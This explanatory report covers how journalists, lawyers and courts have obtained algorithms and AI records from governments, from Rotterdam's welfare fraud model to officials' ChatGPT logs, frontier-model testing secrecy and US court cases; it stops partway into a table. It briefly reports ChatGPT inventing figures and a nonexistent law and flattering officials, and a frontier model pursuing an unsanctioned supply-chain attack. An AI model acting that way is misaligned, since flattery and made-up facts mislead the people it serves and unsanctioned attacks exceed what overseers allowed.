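Rotterdam never agreed to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web page with charts of each variable's distribution. Lighthouse Reports found the underlying records, one row per person, in the page's code. The city admitted the mistake, reported it to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, they decided to keep it until after publication. The city's privacy objection was reasonable. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but someone who knew a recipient well could probably have recognised them from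 315 details about their life.

It's hard to say how much the law contributed to these disclosures. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* calls the first release voluntary, although it answered a formal request. The city shared the model when it faced possible court action, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). But the journalists mention no ruling that forced the city to share it, and they strongly believe they would not have got the file without informal talks. The city released the training data by mistake.

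### How the model ranked people

The model is a gradient boosting machine that combines 500 decision trees. Each tree contains up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether they are female, and gives a value that depends on the answers. Training adds the trees one after another so that each corrects errors made by the earlier ones. The model combines the 500 values into a risk score between 0 and 1.

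The model used 315 input variables. About 20 concerned language, and 54 recorded caseworkers' subjective judgments, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a copy of one of the WIRED articles. For some of these variables, the model treated any remark in a comment field as a 1 and a blank as a 0, so a caseworker's praise affected the score the same way as criticism. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used their notes.

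The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included honest mistakes. About half the people had it, compared with 21% of those whom the city investigated at random. The rate was higher in the training data because the city had also followed anonymous tips and investigated particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If the city had, for example, mostly investigated women after tips and men at random, the model could have rated women as more likely to cheat even if they weren't.

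Each year officials ranked every recipient by score and typically investigated the top 1,000 to 1,500. Anyone in the top 10% was at risk of investigation. Some investigations only involved checking documents, but in others officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. The city says staff always assessed the people the model had flagged and made the final decision about their benefits.

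The model selected at most a third of the people investigated each year, so recipients couldn't tell whether it had selected them. One man, Oran, found out through an access request, which he could not have done from the model file. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) reports that his scores put him in the top 15%, but that the city had picked him in a check on single men.

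### Changing one characteristic at a time

The journalists tested whether the model flagged some groups more often than others. They counted a person as flagged if their score was in the range of the top 10% of the training data, the threshold in the city's own code. Their first test compared real people. Men and women pass it if

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

where P(flagged | woman) is the probability that the model flags a woman. A difference doesn't prove that gender itself matters, because the women might also be younger or have more children. The second test therefore holds every other characteristic, *c*, fixed:

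P(flagged | woman, *c*) = P(flagged | man, *c*)

To run it, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They changed everyone in the first copy to a man and everyone in the second to a woman, then scored both, so each person had two scores that differed only because of gender. They did the same for the other variables, changing some together because their values had to be consistent. For example, a person listed as having no children can't also be listed as having two. They found more than 130 such dependencies.

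| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing the characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Poor Dutch on all the language variables | No separate figure | 2.22 times as likely |
| Parent | Just over twice as likely as non-parents | With one child, 1.09 times the overall rate |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher | 1.25 times as likely; average score almost 0.02 higher |
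| Money problems | More than twice as likely | No separate figure |
| Youth | Higher scores at younger ages | Average score rises by up to 0.109 |

Parenthood itself explains only a small part of the gap in scores between parents and other people. The rest comes from characteristics that are more common among parents, such as having had a past relationship. Being a woman raises the score by almost 0.02, but other differences between the men and women in the data offset about half of that increase.

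Age affected scores more than any other single variable. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so there was very little data on the group to which the model gave the highest scores. But scores also fell with age among older recipients, and the data on those 52 people can't fully explain that.

The journalists repeated their tests on synthetic data made from the real records. The results were mostly similar, and changing only gender still raised women's scores, but the model now flagged men slightly more often than women. If the city had released only synthetic data, the journalists could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group the city investigated more.

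They also combined characteristics to create hypothetical people. A typical 30-year-old man from Rotterdam ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where 30,000 is the riskiest. Making him a woman added 4,542 places, and having two children added 2,134. Being single after a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. The resulting mother ranked 28,717th, past the cut-off of 27,000. These ranks are approximate, because the journalists had to simulate the other 30,000 scores from an average and a spread that the city supplied. The number of places each change added also depends on the order of the changes, as with the interacting factors in Ana's credit score.

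In the most extreme comparison, the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man.

### What documents alone would have shown

The list of variables showed that age mattered most, but it didn't show whether youth or old age raised the score. The journalists also couldn't have rebuilt the model from the source code, because they never received the fraud labels it was trained on. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, which scrutinises the city government, had already warned in 2021 that variables such as fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. With the model file, the journalists could measure how much fluency affected the score.

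The two copies isolated the effect of gender more cleanly than even a full set of past scores could have. Having the model also let the journalists repeat a test as often as they liked on the version the city had used in 2020 and 2021.

The documents were still useful because they led to a finding that nobody could have made from the model. The source code contained a test for whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The city confirmed that it had never run that test, though it said it had run similar ones.

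Rotterdam's model runs in R, a free statistics program. The weights of a frontier model would be far harder to run, but an investigator with enough access to a fixed version of the model could change one detail of the input and compare the answers without having a copy.

### Accuracy and missing outcomes

The city's evaluation found that the model was only 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If random checks find a breach of the rules 21% of the time, this suggests that checks on people the model selected would find one about 32% of the time, so roughly two in three of those people would have broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, examined the city's chart of correct and false alarms and called the results "essentially random guessing". That seems slightly harsh if the 50% figure is right, but even a real improvement of this size is a weak reason to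 search someone's home.

The journalists could not check whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because the city refused to say which people in the training data had committed fraud. Their tests show that the model gave migrants and mothers higher scores, but not whether these groups broke the rules more often than others. The withheld fraud labels might not have settled this either, since they partly reflect whom the city chose to investigate.

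The answer may not matter for discrimination law. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent public body, considers it indirect discrimination on the basis of origin to select people as high risk because of their language.

### Rotterdam's response

The journalists gave the city three weeks to respond to their results. The city called them "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable", accepted the overall findings of bias, and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it. Yet in 2021 Richard Moti, a member of the city government, had said publicly that there was no bias in the model's input or output.

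The city now regarded the language variables as an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. It said no such model could ever be completely free of bias. When the articles appeared, the city was selecting people at random while it worked on a replacement. It promised to make the new model as transparent as possible but declined to give the journalists any details.

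### Requests to other governments

The team made more than a hundred requests in eight European countries, according to its account for the Pulitzer Center; Lighthouse's project page says a dozen. Neither source gives a full count of the results. Some agencies sent only technical documents, and others only code. Of the dozens of cities the team contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code, so the other requests are a better guide to what someone can expect.

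In mySociety's *How Access to Information can help us understand AI decision making*, Gabriel Geiger, one of the journalists, now recommends making requests in three stages. He starts with documents that should exist for any such project, such as contracts and the data protection impact assessments that set out a system's risks to people's privacy and other rights. He then asks for staff manuals, variables and performance evaluations, and finally for code, training data and the model. An agency that receives all of this in one request may stop discussing the request. But Dutch authorities commonly take six months to answer, so three stages can take a year and a half.

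American agencies were no more predictable in the late 2010s, when Katherine Fink, a media scholar at Pace University, studied how they responded to requests for algorithms. She also examined the relevant laws and court rulings and concluded that both policy and practice were inconsistent.

The best recent figures come from Britain. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) analysed 51 freedom of information requests about automated fraud detection at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system. People had made the requests since 2018 through the public website WhatDoTheyKnow.

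| Result | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 7 | 14% |
| Partial answer | 24 | 47% |
| Refusal | 16 | 31% |
| Information not held | 4 | 8% |

The requests produced 44 documents, some so heavily redacted that they revealed little more than a system's name. None of the disclosures Currie and Spring describe was a model or its source code. The sample covers one department and leaves out requests made by other means, so it can't show how British authorities respond in general.

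The results also depended on who asked and how persistent they were. Four requesters got documents only after complaining to the regulator, the ICO, while others who asked for the same information accepted a refusal. In August 2024 the DWP released an analysis of whether its model for benefit advances treated groups fairly. It had completed the analysis that February and then refused it to two other people. The analysis found bias related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, and was the only bias audit the department released in seven years.

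Requests for named documents worked better than general questions, which supports Geiger's advice. But Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* criticizes the department for now withholding information it used to disclose, and for refusing even to name the programming languages it uses. The department sometimes says it will publish the information later, but in a *Decision notice* (2025) the ICO rejected that as a reason to withhold a set of details about AI tools.

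### The argument that disclosure helps cheats

The DWP most often relied on the exemption for law enforcement, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. Lighthouse's team heard a similar argument in every country it approached. The journalists call it baseless for the systems they investigated, because most of the characteristics that Rotterdam's model used, such as age, are difficult or impossible to change.

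They overstate their case a little. Rotterdam's model also counted how often a person had emailed the city, and a recipient could easily send fewer emails. With the model file, they could work out whether that would help. Anyone can now try this on *Rotterdam Risk Score*, a public website that runs the released model. But the city had stopped using the model about a year before it released the file, so nobody could use the file to escape an investigation. The remaining risk was that a replacement would work similarly. Requesters who are told that disclosure would help people escape investigation could ask for a retired version, although the evidence would then arrive too late for many of the people the model had affected.

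The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters is more convincing for systems that compare records. When a benefits agency checks for undeclared savings at certain banks, a claimant could move the money if they knew which banks it checked. The DWP used the same argument to withhold an analysis of whether a model is fair to disabled people. It is much less convincing there, because a fraudster could learn almost nothing from such an analysis.

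Regulators sometimes accept the argument. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, asked the DWP for its impact assessments and received redacted copies. The ICO agreed that the department could withhold the rest to prevent crime, and Hurfurt appealed to a tribunal, according to Winson's *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP*.

### The argument that the supplier owns the system

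Rotterdam had developed its own model since 2018, which probably made it easier to release than the models that many public bodies buy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, asked agencies about Fraudcaster, a commercial system for detecting benefit fraud. Many never replied. Some sent contracts that required the supplier to provide tests of whether the system worked, but when EPIC asked for the results, agencies objected that the results were proprietary or confidential. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that EPIC still didn't know all of the system's input variables. Some Americans have learned more about such systems by suing over their benefits.

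Sometimes the authority doesn't have the information either. British councils used software from a company called Xantura to decide how much evidence a person had to provide when claiming housing benefit. Hurfurt asked a few dozen councils for documents, received slightly different ones from each, and combined them into a fairly detailed picture. According to the documents, Xantura would not give even the councils its full list of variables, because that might reveal trade secrets, so the councils could not release the list.

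Hurfurt accepts that protecting trade secrets is legitimate and that disclosure should not bankrupt a company. He wants to change the rules for buying these systems so that suppliers can't hide from the state how the systems work. A public body could, for example, require a supplier to hand over the variables and test results before it signs a contract, and to allow their publication.

A supplier's claim does not matter if the state owns the software. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with energy bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, had requested the code in 2018. The country's transparency council granted access to technical documents and test results but not the code, and two courts then sided with the government.

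According to Civio (2025), the Supreme Court held that the government had not explained how disclosure would harm it, and that intellectual property deserves less protection when a public body owns a program it does not sell. The government had also warned that publishing the code would make the system vulnerable to attack. The court replied that if this were enough, nobody could ever obtain the code of any public program, and that authorities must weigh the actual risks in each case. It gave weight to the fact that BOSCO made decisions automatically and without giving reasons, so one error could deny help to thousands of people.

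Courts and authorities elsewhere had already granted access to parts of similar systems. Gutiérrez David (2023), in *Government by Algorithms at the Light of Freedom of Information Regimes*, discusses examples from education in France, Italy and the UK, and finds growing agreement that source code is a public record unless an exemption applies. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio now plans to use the BOSCO judgment in requests about algorithms in Spain's social security and employment services. BOSCO's code contains the rules it applies, but if any of those other systems use machine learning, Civio will need the trained model as well as the code. Rotterdam's code revealed little about how the model would score a particular person.

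Language models make the supplier problem worse. A public body that uses one through a developer's online service doesn't hold the weights, so it can't release them and doesn't need an exemption to refuse. It may hold the instructions it wrote for the model, its officials' prompts and the results of its own tests, and people have started to request those.

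## Government use of chatbots: requests for prompts and test results

In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary. Reporters in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of chatbot conversations from city governments. Some governments also test frontier models before release, but people who have requested records of those tests have learned very little.

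### Peter Kyle's conversations

Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. On 14 January 2025, a requester asked for his full history in the export format that OpenAI offers users. Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) refused under the cost limit in section 12 of the Act. According to DSIT's *Response* (2025), the export mixed personal and official conversations, and staff would have needed more than 24 hours to make the JSON file readable and separate the two.

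DSIT nevertheless accepted that the official conversations were government records. Under the Act, an authority holds information even if someone else keeps it on the authority's behalf, and DSIT took this to cover anything related to Kyle's official role. Its reasoning depended on the content of the conversation, so an official can't avoid the Act just by using a personal account. johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts* attributes the release to Kyle's use of a government device, but DSIT's reasoning doesn't mention one.

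DSIT also suggested a narrower request that it could afford to answer, for a plain text copy of the prompts Kyle had written as secretary of state and the responses. It received a request in those words the same day and released seven prompts and replies a month later. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. ChatGPT named two without choosing between them. He also asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion meant, and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics.

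The narrower wording made the records less useful to anyone studying ChatGPT, because the released conversations have no dates or model names. The study of donated histories found that the JSON file in an export labels messages with the time and the model, but DSIT had offered to take the text from the HTML file instead. Someone making a similar request could ask for the date and model name of each reply.

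Later requests to DSIT did worse:

| Request, 2025 | Records requested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Kyle's full ChatGPT export | Refused: section 12, cost |
| 11 February | Kyle's official prompts and the replies | Released |
| 14 March | Four other ministers' official prompts and the replies | Refused: section 14, burden |
| 1 April | All ministers' chatbot records, with dates and related documents | Refused: section 12, cost |

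Section 14 covers vexatious requests, which can include those that would simply take too much work to answer. DSIT told the March requester that potentially exempt information was scattered through a substantial volume of data. But the request covered only conversations the ministers had in their official capacity, and its wording was much like that of the successful request for Kyle's conversations. The refusal also refers to Kyle's chatbot history and suggests narrowing the request to emails with a particular subject line. The requester had mentioned neither, so some of the reasoning may have come from another case. On the same day, DSIT withheld internal emails about New Scientist's story.

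The April request was much broader, and DSIT said even finding out whether it held the records would exceed the limit. It advised the requester to name a chatbot, a minister and a date range, but did not promise this would be enough.

New Scientist says its request set a legal precedent. The request is a useful example for others, but one department's decision to release records does not bind other public bodies, and DSIT itself refused the next two requests.

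### City officials in Washington State

Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) reports that Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully, with conversations from nearly every department, while Seattle was still sending its records in instalments. Under Seattle's AI policy, quoted by the local government advisory service MRSC, records generated by such tools may be public records.

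Most conversations were mundane, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet or soften the tone of an email. In others, ChatGPT drafted official letters. Bellingham's mayor sent the state a letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe, and about half of its sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's text. ChatGPT wrote an entire letter about police drones from a three-sentence prompt, and Everett's mayor sent it to a member of Congress. None of the documents Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although Everett had told staff in 2024 to label such material when releasing it for public policy decisions.

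The logs also led to an investigation in Bellingham. An employee had allegedly used ChatGPT to favour a particular vendor for a city contract, according to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*. A procurement fraud expert said the exchanges sounded like a "major red flag" but would not draw a legal conclusion without all the facts. The story, reproduced by APTA, a public transport association, says the records do not suggest a financial motive.

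The cities redacted some conversations, including ones with details of an active police investigation, and released none from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor said she had used ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so her conversations were not saved. She considered that work "transitory", meaning she did not think she had to keep it, and says she now logs in. Several logs end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export their history, probably after learning of Sanford's request. Employees who export their own records could delete some first, and those gaps would be harder to notice, though there is no evidence that anyone did this.

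### What the conversations reveal about ChatGPT

These records are good evidence of what officials did. A prompt shows what an employee wanted, and a reader can compare the reply with the letter the city sent. The records are weaker evidence about the model, though they show it making some clear mistakes. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, cited a nonexistent state law to an Everett police officer, and referred a finance official to a document that doesn't exist.

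Nobody can work out an error rate from these examples, because Sanford picked them out of thousands of pages and some came to light because an employee noticed and complained. An error that nobody noticed would look like any other reply. Checking a random sample of factual claims from the logs would be a better method, but it would still describe only how ChatGPT performed for the employees whose conversations the cities released. *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, Sanford's second article, puts the number of logs from the two cities in the dozens.

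The model also changed during the two years. Some histories began in 2023, and Everett paid for four employees' ChatGPT subscriptions while other staff used the free version. Sanford's report does not identify which models made the errors. OpenAI released GPT-5, which was noticeably less flattering, the same month he published his findings. So readers can't tell from the logs whether a mistake was typical of one model or whether a later model would repeat it.

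Flattery is harder to judge than invented facts. ChatGPT called officials' reports and policies "excellent" and "well-crafted", and described a proposed zoning policy for a low-income area as "thoughtfully designed". The policy may have deserved that praise. An investigator could test this by giving a fixed version of the model the original prompt, then the same prompt with the policy's main provisions reversed. If the model praised both, its praise would be useless as advice. The city's log is still valuable for this test because it contains a real official's prompt.

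Corrections in a log need checking too. In another exchange, ChatGPT summarised 29 public comments as showing significant concern about rapid development. An Everett employee replied that the comments seemed supportive of more housing, and the chatbot responded that it would analyse them again. It might have responded the same way even if its first summary had been right. Someone would need to read the comments to know whether it was, and could probably obtain them with another records request.

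### Requests to American agencies

Federal agencies have received similar requests. Law Street Media's *FOIAengine*, an article based on a database of requests, counted well over 100 about AI during part of 2025, including 36 from journalists and 25 from non-profits. The count covers only agencies that publish monthly logs of their requests, and it doesn't show how many requesters received any records. By comparison, agencies received a record 1.7 million requests of all kinds in the last fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

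The New York Times asked the Treasury for every conversation between a generative AI system and one employee linked to the Department of Government Efficiency. A reporter at Arizona State University asked NASA for audits of AI models, including tests for bias and effectiveness. In September 2026 a military news site, The War Horse, sued the Department of Defense for refusing to disclose how senior officials use generative AI, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

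Requesters have had some success in court over documents about an agency's own models. The publisher Tax Analysts sued the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the "data cards" of its AI models. The IRS relied largely on Exemption 7(E), which protects law enforcement techniques. On 14 October 2026 a judge granted only part of the IRS's motion to end the case in its favour, according to the Justice Department's *Court Decisions Overview*. Other agencies may hold similar documents about the AI they buy.

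### Test results and agreements with developers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models, sometimes before release. Three web searches for freedom of information requests to AISI and one for requests to CAISI found no released test results, and the CAISI search also found no released testing agreement. A request could have succeeded without being publicised, and the searches did not cover the European Commission or procurement agencies.

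The information people have obtained about AISI is mostly administrative. In September 2024 someone asked how it had chosen the guests for a conference in San Francisco and how much public money it would spend. DSIT, which at the time responded on the institute's behalf, released part of the information and answered a follow-up request within ten days.

Outside the freedom of information system, the British government has explained why it is secretive about testing AI models. In January 2026, a minister was asked in a parliamentary question whether the AI Security Institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing, because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute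 says that it can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

Neither statement cites an exemption. If the government refused a formal request for the same reasons, it would probably rely on section 43 (commercial interests) and section 24 (national security). It would then have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A request for a model's overall scores would have a better chance than one for the test questions and answers, which could help someone build a weapon or prepare the next model for the test. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, so requests go there.

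The AI Security Institute (AISI) has voluntarily published much more about the behaviour of frontier models than these requests have produced. In October 2026, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attempt to compromise software that others rely on. But AISI chooses what to publish, and it can't test a model without access, so without access there are no test results to request. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, apparently AISI.

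Agreements with developers are easier to find in Britain. The government has published its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a request for all of a public body's agreements with more than a dozen companies, including Anthropic, failed under section 12 because of the cost.

A request can also show that an agreement has led to little. The consultancy Valliance learned that DSIT had carried out no trials under the OpenAI memorandum in the seven months after its announcement, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The answer covered only DSIT, not OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice at the time.

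The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It could try to withhold the results under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects confidential business information.

### The secret American review framework

The largest known dispute over government records about frontier models concerns the rules for reviewing those models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive early access to certain models. The government would also help select "trusted partners" who could use the models early. In August a White House official said the framework was complete but declined to reveal its contents.

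Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked four agencies for the text on 7 August. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also sought the names of participating companies, the legal authority for the framework, and similar details about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The group sued on 1 September, before the usual 20 working days had passed, to enforce its request for faster processing. By then, neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Department's export control bureau had acknowledged the request, according to Protect Democracy (2026).

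The White House science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything was redacted apart from the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

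| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security. Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The government used Exemption 5 to protect presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. It said it withheld the messages partly because the list of trusted partners came from developers' confidential customer lists.

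The case for withholding the framework itself looks weaker. Exemption 1 protects only properly classified information, yet Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the White House official acknowledging that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, as American rules sometimes allow. Exemption 5 also fits a finished policy poorly, because its protection for internal deliberations mainly covers advice given before a decision. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has filed its own request, called final decisions like this "textbook public records" in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

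The list of withheld records dates the first messages about trusted partners to 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. The government was therefore already clearing organisations for early access while it was still writing the rules. Reporters learned more from people briefed on White House meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

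If Protect Democracy wins, the public will learn how the government reviews frontier models, but not how any particular model performed. The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the thresholds that determine which models need review.

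## Teacher, benefit and insurance algorithms: disclosure in American courts

A public body that refuses a freedom of information request may still have to explain its system in court. Houston's school district refused repeated requests under Texas's Public Information Act for details of the software that scored its teachers. When the teachers sued, their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could. Bloch-Wehba (2020) found in *Access to Algorithms* that Americans challenging automated government decisions have repeatedly obtained key information about how those decisions are made. But she notes that those who have to bring these cases are often poor.

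Early in the case, the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it, and the judge considers whether the defendant would have broken the law if the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Plaintiffs often get little evidence until the judge lets the case proceed, so they have to describe what is wrong with a system before they have seen its records. The claims that the judge allows also limit what evidence plaintiffs can ask for later.

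### Idaho's budget formula

In Idaho, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state cut many of these adults' budgets and refused to disclose the formula behind the cuts, calling it a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho represented the people who sued in 2012, including K.W., the lead plaintiff.

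The plaintiffs had an unusually strong argument for disclosure because the Medicaid Act requires the state to make its method of setting budgets "open to public inspection", as Courthouse News reported. They won an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the state publish its formulas. A federal appeals court upheld the injunction in 2015, when the case covered about 4,000 people. The injunction restored about $30 million of support a year, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

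Richard Eppink, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, described the formula's faults in a 2017 interview with the national ACLU. The state had based it on past records but thrown out about two-thirds of them because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. The state's own tests had found unexplained differences between regions, and the plaintiffs' experts found basic statistical flaws in how the formula was built.

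Discarding records at random would only have made the formula less precise. Discarding bad records does more harm if they belong disproportionately to one group. Suppose 300 people have complex needs that cost $60,000 a year each, and 600 have simpler needs that cost $30,000. The average is $40,000. If the state discards 250 of the first group's records and 350 of the second's, the average of what remains is $35,000, although nobody's needs have changed. An expert could not detect this from the formula alone, and would also need to know which records the state had left out.

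In March 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state's budget formula produced such arbitrary results that it violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. That June, the court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* gave everyone in the programme the right to inspect and copy the state's past, present and future methods of setting budgets. Such access is much better for the public than disclosure under a protective order.

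Secrecy became an issue again when Idaho adopted a different assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, which 20 states and the District of Columbia use. In 2023 a judge rejected the state's attempt to keep its decision-making procedures secret, according to ACLU of Idaho (2023).

### The Houston teachers' scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system made by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

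index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

A teacher with an index below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. With a standard error of 1.5, a teacher with a score of −3.02 would receive that rating, but a teacher with a score of −3.00 would not, because the index would be exactly −2.

The district used these scores to define effectiveness and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In the policy's third year, a quarter of the teachers rated ineffective left under it. A teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014.

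The plaintiffs' expert, the economist Jesse Rothstein, tried to reproduce the scores and failed. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) records that he had far greater access to the code than an individual teacher would get, but does not specify what he saw. It also describes the source code as unavailable to the plaintiffs. He therefore either saw only part of it or saw it on terms that kept it from them.

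Even with the code, a teacher could not have checked her score, because it also depended on other students' results across the state and on SAS's equations, decision rules and assumptions. She received a list of her students and the share of their teaching she was responsible for, which was far too little to check the calculation. The district did not check it either. It told teachers that it would not correct an individual score because SAS would have to rerun the whole analysis at the district's expense, and this could change everyone else's score.

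None of this proves that a particular score was wrong, and the opinion does not identify one that was. The teachers argued that nobody could check whether a score was right. They relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The Houston judge agreed that teachers likewise needed a way to test the accuracy of their scores.

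The teachers had much less success with their criticisms of EVAAS itself. They argued that it was biased against teachers of certain classes and that a teacher's scores swung widely. The judge held that even if all this were true, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had also conceded that there was fairly good evidence linking the scores to teachers' effect on test results. The claims that the system was irrational, vague and discriminatory failed, and only the claim about checking the scores could go to trial.

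The same argument could apply if a government agency fired someone based on a language model's output. If the agency could no longer run that version of the model, the employee would be in much the same position as the air traffic controllers. But constitutional due process binds only public bodies, so people challenging a private company need a different legal claim.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

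Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care.

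nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long they will need to stay in a nursing facility. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that provides the public health benefits of Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages their care after they leave hospital.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, may approve care, but only a medical director, one of about 122 doctors, may deny it. The company maintains that these doctors do not rely on nH Predict, but it acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's case. Even on the company's account, a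 prediction can affect when a patient first risks losing coverage.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims that UnitedHealth had breached its contracts and had not dealt with its customers in good faith survived. He also excused the patients from first completing Medicare's appeals process, according to DLA Piper (2025). UnitedHealth's policy documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims, and the main question became whether those staff and physicians had made them.

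UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused in September 2025, partly because it expected delays and duplicated work, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

### What UnitedHealth had to produce

In a large case, the two sides usually negotiate over whose files to search and which words to search for. UnitedHealth searched the files of 16 people, along with some shared sources, using 22 sets of search terms. The 16 people's files yielded more than 50,000 documents, or 37,749 after the company removed duplicates and combined email threads. By February 2026 it had given the plaintiffs over 5,500 documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages.

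The plaintiffs wanted much more, and on 9 March Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted part of their request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
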